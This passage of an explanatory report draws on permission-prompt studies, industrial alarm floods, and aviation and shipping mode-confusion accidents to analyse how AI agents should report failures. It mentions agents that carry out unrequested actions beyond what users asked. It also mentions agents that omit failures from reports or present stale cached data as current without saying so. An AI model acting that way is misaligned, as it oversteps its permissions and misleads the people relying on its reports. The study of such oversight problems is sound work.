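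The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that answered every prompt, and 14.5 points less than the automatic review. The agent carried out 148 unrequested actions in that group, and participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt. Yan compared the three designs as wholes, so something other than the number of prompts may have caused the difference. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to overload anyone.

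Better information seems to help more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each about an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
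|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People took longer to read the fuller prompts and rated them as more demanding, yet approved fewer unsafe requests, contrary to a simple view of overload. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and the experiment was too short to produce much fatigue. Half of the requests shown to the volunteers were unsafe, whereas real users see far fewer dangerous ones. When almost every request is harmless, people may stop reading even very good prompts.

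*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents on public software projects, in a dataset covering seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people did not rise.

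Yu and colleagues think that habituation, or desensitization, explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who came to approve more also tended to comment less. But reviewers would also comment less if the agents' code contained fewer mistakes, which is possible because the companies behind the agents updated them during the period. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they could not tell whether reviewers were approving more bad changes or seeing more good ones.

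### Why a prompt is only a proxy for a failure report

Certain types of action, such as running a command, trigger a permission prompt whether or not anything has gone wrong. A failure report is a claim that something has gone wrong. Users who learn to approve prompts have learned that commands are usually safe, but not how often failure reports are true.

Permission prompts also pause the agent's work until someone answers, and approving is the quickest way to restart it. An agent usually reports a failure after the work has stopped, and ignoring that report doesn't get the work done. A sales manager who receives a sales report without the Asia figures still needs them, so she has a reason to act that a developer clicking through prompts does not.

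Finally, prompts are far more frequent than failure reports. A developer may see more prompts in an afternoon than the manager sees reports in several years. For these reasons, people would probably tire of specific, accurate failure reports more slowly than the studies of prompts suggest. The studies may be a better guide to how people respond to warnings that an agent gives whether or not anything has failed.

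### The same caveat in every report

Suppose the sales agent ends every monthly report with "Some data may be incomplete. Please verify important figures." Because the caveat appears every month, it can't help the manager tell which reports have missing figures. If 10% of them do, the chance that a given report has one is 10% with or without the caveat. In September, the Asia query times out, and the agent adds "The Asia data may be incomplete" just above the usual caveat.

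The overload explanation predicts little harm in her case, because one extra sentence a month takes a few seconds to read. Overload would matter more to someone who receives 50 reports a day, or whose agent attaches ten caveats to each one. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which the odds of remembering a message fell by 41% for each additional message per week.

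If she has become desensitized, she will miss the September warning because it looks like the line she always skips. Research on consent dialogs suggests why. Hossain and colleagues report that Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept a dialog without much thought if it resembles familiar boilerplate. Changing the caveat's wording each month would help keep her reading.

According to the cry-wolf explanation, new wording would not help for long, because the reader has learned that the agent adds a caveat whatever happens. The agent would have to add the caveat only when something had failed, so that she had a reason to read it.

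The studies of permission prompts do not test these predictions, since none varied a caveat in a finished report. An experiment could divide users into four groups. One would see the same caveat in every report, another a caveat with changing wording, another a caveat only after a failure, and the last no caveat. After either 5 or 50 reports, each user would receive a report with one real, specific failure, and the researchers would count how many people in each group investigated it. If users who saw changing wording investigated the failure no more often than those who saw the fixed caveat, but users who saw a caveat only after failures did so much more often, the results would favor the cry-wolf explanation over desensitization.

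## Alarm floods and the rules for what deserves an alarm

Alarm fatigue builds up over weeks or months, but an alarm flood can overwhelm an attentive operator within minutes. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines a flood as more alarms than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

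### How one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

Pipes, power lines and control signals connect the equipment in a refinery, so a fault in one place disturbs many others. If a pump stops, the tank that feeds it fills up and the tank it supplies runs low. A furnace that depends on the flow overheats, and a safety system shuts it down. Each of these changes can trigger an alarm, and so can the effects of the shutdown, even though the safety system worked correctly.

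Many measurements also have more than one alarm, such as one for a high tank level and another for a very high level. If the level hovers around a limit, the same alarm may start and stop dozens of times, which engineers call chattering. A pump failure that disturbs 30 measurements with two alarms each can produce 60 alarms before any of them repeats.

The operator has one problem but receives 60 separate warnings, and has to work out how they are connected while more arrive. All 60 may be correct, so more accurate sensors would not help.

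### The Milford Haven explosion

On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and the operators spent hours trying to keep it running. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open, a false reading much like the one at Three Mile Island. Pumps kept filling the vessel with flammable liquid, and the excess flowed into the system that burns off waste gas, where a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

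The two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, according to *Better alarm handling*, an information sheet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or about 125 per operator in ten minutes. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a report on research by a consortium of process companies, cites an estimate that an operator needs about a minute per alarm during a burst. At that pace, the two operators would have needed more than two hours to handle all 275.

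HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes besides the alarm flood, including poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and the decision to keep running a unit that the operators should have shut down. The control room screens also gave no overview of the process. A screen comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out could have shown the operators that the valve was shut, which removing most of the alarms would not have done.

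### Qantas flight 32

On November 4, 2010, a turbine disc in one of the left engines of an Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after takeoff from Singapore. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes how fragments tore through the wing and belly and damaged about 650 wires. The plane lost one of its hydraulic systems and part of its electrical supply, and the damage also affected the brakes, flight controls, fuel system and other engines. The pilots received warnings about all of these problems.

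The plane's monitoring system sorted the warnings into three levels and displayed the most important first, along with the steps for dealing with it. A more important warning would interrupt a less important one. The pilots therefore didn't have to choose which problem to work on next, but they had to decide whether to believe the warnings. The damage seemed to be on the left, yet one warning concerned a hydraulic system powered by the engines on the right. They called up the engine and hydraulic displays, discussed what they saw and concluded that the monitoring system was probably working. Airbus later confirmed that every message they had seen matched a real condition.

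The pilots also used their own judgment, declining to transfer more fuel between tanks because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact. When one of them went into the cabin to look at the wing, a passenger who was also a pilot for the airline pointed out a fuel leak visible in the tail camera's view on the entertainment screen.

The flood still took up much of their attention. The first round of procedures lasted about 50 minutes. Some completed fuel procedures came back after a computer reset, and a message about low oil in the destroyed engine kept returning. Cabin crew who tried to report the damage could not get an answer from the cockpit. The warnings gave the pilots a list of tasks, but the pilots began to understand the overall effect on the plane only as they finished those tasks and looked through the system displays themselves, up to 70 minutes after the engine burst.

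They landed safely, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt. The ranked procedures probably helped, but the pilots also had advantages that the operators at Milford Haven lacked. The plane was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they could circle while they worked. Five pilots were in the cockpit because of a training exercise. The ATSB thought the usual captain and first officer would probably have responded similarly, though they might have needed longer.

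### What the guidance requires

Process engineers have written rules to prevent alarm floods. The best known are in the British guide EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), and the American standard ISA-18.2. According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), ISA-18.2 builds on EEMUA 191 and has an international counterpart, IEC 62682.

Their central rule is that every alarm needs a defined response. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that the operator must have enough time to carry out that response before the situation gets worse. A message that a pump has started as planned is not an alarm, because the operator has nothing to do. If a tank will overflow two minutes after its alarm sounds and closing the valve by hand takes five, the alarm has a defined response but comes too late. The checklist in *Alarm handling*, by the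 oil and gas industry group HPOG, also covers whether some alarms demand an action that the company should have automated.

Engineers set an alarm's priority by the consequences of ignoring it and the time available to respond. A possible explosion in five minutes ranks above both a spoiled batch in five minutes and a possible explosion in five hours.

The guidance also sets limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. Emerson, which sells control systems, lists typical figures:

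| Measure | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Alarms per ten minutes, on average | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Share of ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Share of alarms with medium priority | About 15% | Over 25% |
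| Share of alarms with low priority | About 80% | Under 50% |

The first three targets all set the same rate, at most one alarm every five minutes, over different periods. According to Chemical Engineering, all three documents treat 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage, and the targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents. Because the later documents built on the earlier one, their agreement is weaker support for the targets than three independent findings would be.

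Companies sometimes give high priority to more alarms than the guidance recommends. In a thesis, Hills examined alarm data from two companies and found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended share. If that share is 5%, about 25 to 30% of their alarms had high priority. An engineer who considers each alarm by itself can usually imagine a serious consequence, but when 80 of 275 alarms are marked urgent, the labels no longer help an operator decide which to handle first.

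### Rationalisation, suppression and first causes

Companies reduce the number of alarms through a process they call rationalisation. A team reviews every alarm in the plant and asks what could cause it, what the operator should do, what would happen if the operator did nothing, and how soon. If an alarm requires no action from the operator, the team removes it or turns it into a log entry. The team does this before any emergency, when people have time to argue about individual alarms.

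Rationalisation alone can't prevent a flood, because an alarm that is useful by itself may be redundant when it arrives with 59 others. Low flow in a pipe needs a response if the pump is running, but if the pump has stopped, the operator already knows why the flow is low. Engineers can program the system to hide the alarm whenever the pump is off, which is called suppression.

A first-cause indication marks the first alarm in a group. It is simpler than suppression because it needs no model of how one fault leads to another. But the first alarm may not come from the part that failed, because sensors report at different speeds and some faults have no alarm. On flight 32, the first message was about an overheated turbine, and investigators later traced the failure to a crack in an oil pipe. The pilots could not repair a pipe in the air, so they only needed the message to identify which engine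 to shut down.

Aircraft also hold back warnings when a distraction would be dangerous. The A380 divides a flight into 12 phases, from switching on the electrical power to five minutes after the last engine stops. During takeoff and the initial climb, it delays many warnings that can wait. A pilot accelerating down a runway has seconds to decide whether to stop, and a message about a minor fault could take up those seconds. The system shows the message later if it still applies.

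### When suppression hides the wrong alarm

Suppose the pump stops and, at the same time, a pipe beyond it starts to leak. Both faults reduce the flow. If the system hides the low-flow alarm because the pump is off, it may hide the only sign of the leak. The suppression rule works only when the stopped pump is the sole cause of the low flow.

The pilots of Flight 32 doubted a warning about the right-hand hydraulic system because the failed engine was on the left, but the warning was true. A rule that hid only the known effects of that engine's failure would have made the warning stand out, while a rule that hid all hydraulic warnings after an engine failure would have concealed it.

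The rules for flight phases also depend on events happening in the expected order. After landing, the pilots could not shut down another left engine because the damage had cut its controls. Some messages that normally appear on the ground stayed hidden, because the system was set to hold them back until the last engine stopped. Firefighters stopped the engine with foam about three hours after landing. The ATSB does not report that the missing messages caused any harm, but the pilots were already dealing with leaking fuel and hot brakes, and had only one cockpit display left.

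Holding back a message is safer than deleting it if the operator can still find it. A plant can keep suppressed alarms in a separate list, so someone who doubts the main explanation can look for evidence against it.

### How much these measures help operators

The evidence that companies can reduce the number of alarms is stronger than the evidence that operators then perform better. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* compared alarm rates at member companies' plants with the EEMUA recommendations and related them to factors such as plant complexity and how far each plant had rationalised its alarms. This comparison can show whether rationalised plants have fewer alarms. To show that their operators find faults sooner, researchers would have to give operators the same simulated faults with and without the extra alarms.

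The reliability figures in safety guidance do not settle this either. HSE's *Control systems* says designers typically assume that an operator of a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. A failure rate of one in a hundred may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These figures are planning assumptions, and they don't separate the effect of better alarms from that of better training.

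The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) explains why reducing the number of alarms is not enough. A company could meet the target of 12 an hour by removing useful alarms, or by keeping 12 that nobody understands. The case for defined responses and clear priorities is stronger than the case for any particular number, because an operator can't act on an alarm without knowing what to do.

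### One expired login and 40 errors

Suppose the sales manager asks her agent for a quarterly review with ten results, such as a sales table for each region and a worldwide total. The agent makes 200 tool calls. The login for the Asia database expired the night before, so 40 of the calls fail. The agent tries ten Asia queries three times each, which produces 30 login errors. Six charts then fail because they have no data, and four attempts to open a file fail because the queries never created it.

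One possible report accurately lists all 40 errors in order, with the step number and the text that each tool returned. Operators are said to need a minute per alarm, and at that rate the manager would spend 40 minutes on the report. She would probably spot the repeated login error much sooner, but she would still have to work out whether the chart and file errors were separate problems.

The 40-line list also omits the most damaging consequence, which is that the worldwide total is wrong. When the agent calculated it, the spreadsheet tool added only the figures for Europe and the Americas and returned no error. The manager is in the position of the pilots on flight 32, who had a long list of faults before they knew what the plane could still do.

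A better report might read: "The review is incomplete because the login for the Asia database has expired. The Asia sales table is missing, and the worldwide total covers only Europe and the Americas. The other eight results are complete. Please renew the login, and I will rerun the Asia queries." It gives the cause, the two affected results and the one action needed.

To write this report, the agent has to suppress 39 errors, and it may suppress the wrong one. Suppose a colleague had deleted one of the missing files, so its error had nothing to do with the login. If the agent attributes all 40 errors to the login, the manager will renew it and expect a complete review. A rerun would expose the mistake, since the file would still be missing. But if the agent skipped the rerun or filled the gap from another source, the manager might never find out.

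Agents already tend to leave failures out of their reports, and an instruction to be brief makes that easier. An agent could reduce this risk by adding a sentence that accounts for every error: "Of 200 tool calls, 40 failed, 30 because of the login and 10 because they needed data from those 30." Ordinary software could check the total against the log, but not whether the causes were right. The report should link to the full list of errors so that readers can check the causes.

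### Rules that need a known plant

The rule about defined responses carries over almost directly. An error belongs in the log if the manager can do nothing about it and it does not affect her results, such as a query that succeeded on the second attempt. But "response" needs a broader definition, because she should know that the total excludes Asia even if nobody can restore the database this week. She can respond by no longer quoting the total as a worldwide figure.

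It also makes sense to prioritize the problems in a report by consequence and time, but the agent may not know enough to do so. A missing Asia figure is urgent if the manager presents the review to the board in an hour, but minor if she only wants to see a trend. Engineers at a plant discuss the consequences of each alarm in advance, whereas an agent knows how the manager will use the review only if she has mentioned it or the agent can find out, for example from her calendar.

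The benchmark alarm rates do not apply to failure reports, because they describe what a trained operator can handle during a shift, while the plant is running and each alarm needs immediate attention. The manager reads her report after the work has stopped. No comparable experience supports a limit on the number of failures in a report. If 12 unrelated failures each need a different action, the report should include all of them.

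Rationalisation and suppression depend most on knowing the plant. Engineers can decide that a stopped pump explains low flow because they have drawings of the pipes and a fixed list of alarms. An agent may combine tools in an order nobody has tried, so nobody can write down in advance that step 31 will cause the error at step 112. The model has to infer the connection during the run, without a team to review its reasoning.

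Developers can still rationalise the part that stays the same. They know the agent's tools and many of the errors those tools return, so they can specify a cause, a response and a priority for each known error. They could also have the software stop retrying after the first login error, which would have prevented 29 of the 40 errors in the example. An expired login suits this treatment because it usually returns a recognisable error and has an obvious remedy. Developers cannot do the same for unsignalled failures, which return no error.

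## Mode awareness and mode confusion

An expired login returns an error, but a machine can also respond to a fault by changing how it works, with no break in its output. A ship's autopilot that loses its satellite positions may keep steering by an estimated position, and an agent that can't reach a database may write its report from an old copy. The person in charge then needs to know how the machine is working, which engineers call its mode.

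### Modes, mode errors and automation surprises

A mode is a machine state that determines how the machine behaves and what a given command or display means. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) give the example of a remote control that works a TV, a stereo, a VCR and a cable box. A viewer presses "VCR" to start a film. When the phone rings, she presses "mute", but the sound continues because "mute" works only in TV mode. The remote doesn't show its mode, so she has to remember which device she selected last.

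A mode error is an action that is wrong in the current mode but would have been right in another. Mode awareness can prevent such errors. Someone who is wrong about the current mode, or about what the machine will do next, has mode confusion. An automation surprise occurs when the machine does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something she did expect. A user can be confused about the mode for hours before anything surprises her.

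According to Woods and Sarter, pilots usually discover mode confusion from the plane's behavior, not its displays. For example, they may notice that the plane has flown through the altitude where it should have leveled off, which may leave them little time to recover. Surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. AI agents meet the first condition by design, and the second is probably true of many of their users.

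### Automation that changes mode by itself

Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which changed mode only on command. A user who lost track of the mode could do no harm until she pressed something. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this account no longer fit cockpit automation. A flight management system, which can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, also changes mode without a new command from the pilot, such as when the plane reaches a target altitude. If a pilot asks for too steep a climb, it may switch modes to keep the plane at a safe speed.

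When the mode changes without a command, the pilot's only error may be failing to notice and intervene. Sarter and Woods call this an error of omission, as opposed to the errors of commission in earlier research. Errors of omission are harder to design against. An engineer can disable a button that would be dangerous in the current mode, but a pilot who misses a change hasn't pressed anything that could be disabled.

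A mode can also change as a side effect of a command. Sarter and Woods describe an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The plane had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the plane keeps up its speed by descending. Pilots could select this mode directly or trigger it by choosing a lower altitude when the plane was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot triggered it the second way without realizing how close he was to that target, so he had no reason to look for a mode change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

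### What pilots know and notice

Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots, one at a time, on a simulated Boeing 737 flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown highly automated planes for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were completing their training. Fewer than six had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route.

The pilots did much worse on a question about aborting a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle would push the levers forward again after the pilot pulled them back, so the pilot had to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. Three of those 16 realized their mistake when the researchers asked about it directly, which suggests that they knew about the step but did not apply that knowledge. Only five of the 20 could name both mode labels they should expect to see during takeoff.

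The pilots described the aborted takeoff instead of performing it, and two said they would have held the levers back by hand. The researchers also picked situations that earlier work had shown to be difficult. The results therefore show gaps in the pilots' understanding, but not how often pilots lose track of a mode on an ordinary flight.

More experience may not close these gaps. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analyzed questionnaires in which 178 airline pilots tried to explain why properly working automation had done something unexpected. For a plane that overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn, as a human pilot easily could, 83% gave only acceptable explanations. The figure fell to 49% for a plane that did not go to a new altitude because it had already begun to level off at the old one, and to 21%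 for a plane that missed its altitude limits during a programmed descent.

Captains averaged about 9,400 hours in automated planes and first officers about 2,100, but experience did not predict how well pilots did. Some scenarios may not have applied to the planes they flew, which could have lowered the scores.

Two other studies examined whether pilots notice which mode is active in flight. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) had 12 airline pilots fly simulated landing approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. During one approach, an experimenter triggered a different mode, which holds a chosen rate of descent, and the plane sank quickly below its intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots failed to detect the high descent rate before the plane was significantly off the path. They had their usual instruments and a display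 in their forward view, so more screens would not obviously have helped. The sample was small, and each pilot faced only one such event.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots during a simulated Boeing 747 flight. The pilots looked at the basic flight instruments far more than at the mode displays, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at a mode label without working out what it meant for the plane. A brighter label might attract more glances but would not help pilots understand what the mode means for the plane.

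### The Strasbourg accident

On January 20, 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The plane was descending at about 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the correct rate. French investigators could not establish why, but one of their main explanations was that the pilots had confused the same two modes that Johnson and Pritchett later used.

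Pilots entered either the descent angle or the rate of descent in the same window. "−3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, while "−33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. Sarter and Woods point out that on this kind of display the two targets look almost the same, although they sound very different when spoken. The pilot has to check a separate mode indication to know what the number means. Airbus later changed the window to show the rate of descent in four digits, so that "−3300" no longer resembled an angle.

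### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 9, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the receiver's antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes into the trip. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. Dead reckoning can't detect sideways drift from wind and current.

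The receiver signaled the change in four ways:

- It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm. But it was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officers probably could not hear it.
- It displayed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" to indicate that it had no satellite position, both in small letters on a screen three inches high.
- It closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but the installers had not connected one.
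- It marked its position data as invalid, but the autopilot had not been programmed to check for this.

The autopilot's manufacturer did not know that the receiver would fall back to dead reckoning. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) points out that the main console therefore switched from satellite positions to estimated ones without any perceptible change.

According to the NTSB, the officers missed the change for more than 34 hours. Every hour they plotted the ship's position from the receiver's coordinates, which were on the same screen as "DR" and "SOL". All of them testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them on this trip. They seem to have copied the coordinates without taking in the rest of the screen. Bainbridge had warned that people can keep a log in much the same way.

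They also relied on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 meters. Once the GPS receiver was using dead reckoning too, both positions came from the same speed and heading data, so they agreed almost perfectly while the ship drifted off course. Another receiver, which used radio stations on land, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer and the navigator said they had occasionally compared the two receivers, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had done so deliberately to verify the ship's position.

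On the second evening, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. When an object appeared on the radar at the right time and place, he took it for the buoy, although sunset glare kept him from seeing it. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer then took over. He never found the next buoy, but because the GPS showed the ship on course, he told the captain that he had seen it. Lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action. At 10:25 p.m. the ship ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

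The officers failed to notice a change that the machine had made, and then relied on the wrong position to interpret what they saw. This was not a mode error in the original sense, because they gave no command that suited one mode and not the other. The NTSB blamed their over-reliance on the automation, but also their training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to respond to signs that the ship was off course. A shallow-water alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still on its harbor setting of zero. The undetected mode change therefore explains why the ship was off course, but not why every later safeguard failed.

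### A formal test for ambiguous displays

In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (2000), Degani, Heymann and colleagues use mathematics to check whether a display gives operators the information they need about a machine. An incident that Degani and Andre describe illustrates the problem. Degani was driving in slow traffic on a rainy night and set his cruise control to 40 mph. When the traffic sped up, he overrode the system with the gas pedal and drove at about 60 mph for some ten miles, and by then he had forgotten about the cruise control. On the exit ramp, he took his foot off the pedal and expected the car to keep slowing down. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

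Before he released the pedal, the car could have been in either of two states:

| | Cruise control on, no speed set | Cruise control set to 40 mph and overridden |
|---|---|---|
| What the driver sees | The switch is at "on" | The switch is at "on" |
| What happens when he releases the pedal | The car keeps slowing down | The car slows to 40 mph and holds that speed |

The test can be written simply. Let *D*(*s*) be what the user sees when the machine is in state *s*, and let *N*(*s*) be whatever she needs to know about that state for her task, such as what the machine will do next. The display is adequate only if, for every two states *s*₁ and *s*₂:

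If *D*(*s*₁) = *D*(*s*₂), then *N*(*s*₁) = *N*(*s*₂)

States that look the same must be the same in every way that matters to the user. The cruise control does not meet this requirement, because even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not tell from the controls which of the two things would happen.

The driver could have known if he had remembered setting the speed, but Andre and Degani deliberately exclude memory from their test because they think a display should make it unnecessary. A fuller version of the test includes the user's mental model, meaning their beliefs about which modes exist and what makes the machine switch between them. The analyst applies the same events to the machine and the mental model, and looks for any sequence that leaves them in different modes. A driver with a good memory would pass because he had pressed the button himself, but the officers on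 the Royal Majesty had no action to remember because they hadn't pressed anything.

The test measures only whether information is available, so a display can pass even if nobody notices what it shows. The ship's main console fails because it looked the same in both modes. The receiver passes because it displayed "DR", but the officers missed that too.

### The cached copy

Suppose the sales manager's agent uses a query tool that keeps a copy of the Asia database in case the live one does not respond. The tool last updated the copy at the end of September 24. On October 1, the live database is down, so the tool reads the copy and returns sales of $2.3 million instead of the $2.9 million the live database would have given. The agent writes, "The September report is complete. Sales across the three regions were $9.6 million."

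To apply the test, we list the states and then ask what the manager needs to know. The agent's Asia figure comes either from the live database or from the copy. The manager plans to send the total to the board, so she needs to know whether it covers the whole month, which depends on where the Asia figure came from.

Then we compare what she sees in each state. With the live database, the agent would have written the same two sentences with a total of $10.2 million. The number is different, but she doesn't know in advance what it should be, and the live database could also have produced $9.6 million in a slower month. The report fails because she can't tell from it which state she is looking at.

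Her mental model doesn't help either, because she believes that the agent always reads the live database and may not know that a copy exists. When the query fails and the agent switches to the copy, she still believes it is reading the live database. Unlike the driver, she can't work out the mode by remembering what she did, because the agent switched while working alone.

The same test applies one step earlier, between the tool and the agent. If the tool returns the old rows with a success code and no date, the agent has no way to detect that they are old, and even an honest agent will write a misleading report. If the tool includes the date of the copy, the agent has the information but may ignore it, as the autopilot ignored the mark showing that its data were invalid. The tool's developer and the agent's developer may each assume that the other will warn the user.

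If the agent checks its Asia total against a chart drawn from the same copy of the data, the two will agree even when the copy is old. The ship's position alarm had the same flaw. Checking the date of the latest sale in the table would be more useful, because sales that stop on the 24th of the month are a sign of old data.

The agent could pass the test by adding one sentence: "The live database was down, so the Asia figure comes from a copy made on September 24 and leaves out the last six days of the month."

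### Modes that an agent can change

An agent can change more than its data source without the user noticing:

| What changes | Example | What the user may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | The agent reads a cached copy in place of a live database | The figures are current |
| Tool | It can't open a web page, so it uses a search engine's summary | It read the whole page |
| Model | A smaller model takes over partway through the task | The model she chose did all the work |
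| Permission level | It runs commands that it used to ask about | It will ask before doing anything risky |
| Execution | It makes a payment in a test system | The money has been sent |

Developers have documented some of these switches. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that a router chose between a faster model and one that reasoned for longer, and that smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the automatic switcher had broken for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to make it clearer which model was answering. As with Woods and Sarter's pilots, the problem showed up in the system's behavior. But this case involved a chatbot, not an agent, and the router was faulty rather than switching as intended.

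Permission levels also change. Now that Anthropic's automated check is the default in Claude Code, commands that once brought up a prompt may run without one. Anthropic announced the change, but a user who missed the announcement might still expect to be asked. In some of the complaints described earlier about agents and files, users had turned the prompts off themselves, which makes these cases more like Degani's forgotten cruise control.

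The evidence on data sources comes from experiments with deliberately broken tools, such as those by Sethi and colleagues, in which models sometimes presented old data as current. The examples of the web page and the payment are plausible, but none of the studies of agents' reports discussed so far measured how often such switches happen or go unreported. The researchers also didn't ask users which source, model or permission level they thought an agent had used. Mode confusion among users of agents is therefore still a prediction, though a reasonable one, based on aviation and shipping.

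### Mode displays and announced changes

People can overlook a mode display, even though it is the most obvious remedy. The pilots in the eye-tracking study rarely looked at theirs, and the ship's officers did not notice the letters next to the coordinates they were copying. This is hard to avoid because, as Sarter and Woods explain, little changes during most of a flight, so pilots don't watch the mode labels all the time. They have to predict when a change is due and look then. That works for a planned change, such as leveling off, but not for a fallback that nobody expects.

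Displays can still remove ambiguity for people who do look, as the four-digit window did after Strasbourg. An agent could do something similar by putting the limitation in the figure's label. The ship's officers could copy the coordinates without the letters, but if the manager's table has a row called "Asia sales, September 1–24", she is less likely to paste the number into a slide without its dates. This idea comes from two accidents and would need testing with readers of agents' reports.

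When a system announces each mode change, users don't have to be looking at the right moment to notice it. After the Royal Majesty ran aground, the NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, automatic comparison of independent receivers, and clear notices to the crew when position data become invalid. It concluded that an alarm that kept sounding would have alerted the officers to the antenna problem shortly after they left port.

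That seems right for this voyage, but erratic GPS data had a history of setting off the ship's position alarm. If every brief loss of signal had set off another alarm, the crew might have become used to silencing it. An agent has an advantage because it can wait until it has finished and report only the changes that affected the result.

Sarter and Woods also consider a stricter rule, under which everyone involved, including the machine, must agree to a change before it takes effect. They doubt this would work for every input, since automation is supposed to reduce people's work. For an agent, the rule would mean more permission prompts, with the problems already described, and would stop an overnight task until the manager woke up. It makes more sense for a few changes with serious consequences, such as switching from a test system to real payments.

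### Training and written procedures

Sarter and Woods recommended training that gives pilots practice in using their knowledge of the modes, not just reciting it. Mauro and colleagues' questionnaire results suggest that the usual training and thousands of flying hours do not reliably provide this. They recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues and what it does when it reaches that target or fails to. They had not tested whether such training works.

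Explaining the technology to users may backfire. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants write a cover letter with one. Some first watched a video about how to use the assistant, while others watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions.

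People who knew how the assistant worked found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They also tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and their eight-person pilot study had supported that prediction, so the result needs repeating. The researchers suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. However, the assistant did not change modes, and a general explanation is different from a specific warning such as "this tool uses old data when the database is down".

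Airlines also have written procedures for when pilots should check the mode. In a survey published in AeroSafety World (2010), Hemant Bhana asked 276 pilots at a US airline how often they checked it. During maneuvers such as starting a descent, 76% said they checked at least 86% of the time. After an interruption, only 20% said they checked that often. The airline's manual had instructions in bold type to verify the modes during all phases of flight and to say them aloud at certain points, but very little guidance about interruptions. Bhana concluded that clear written rules make pilots more careful.

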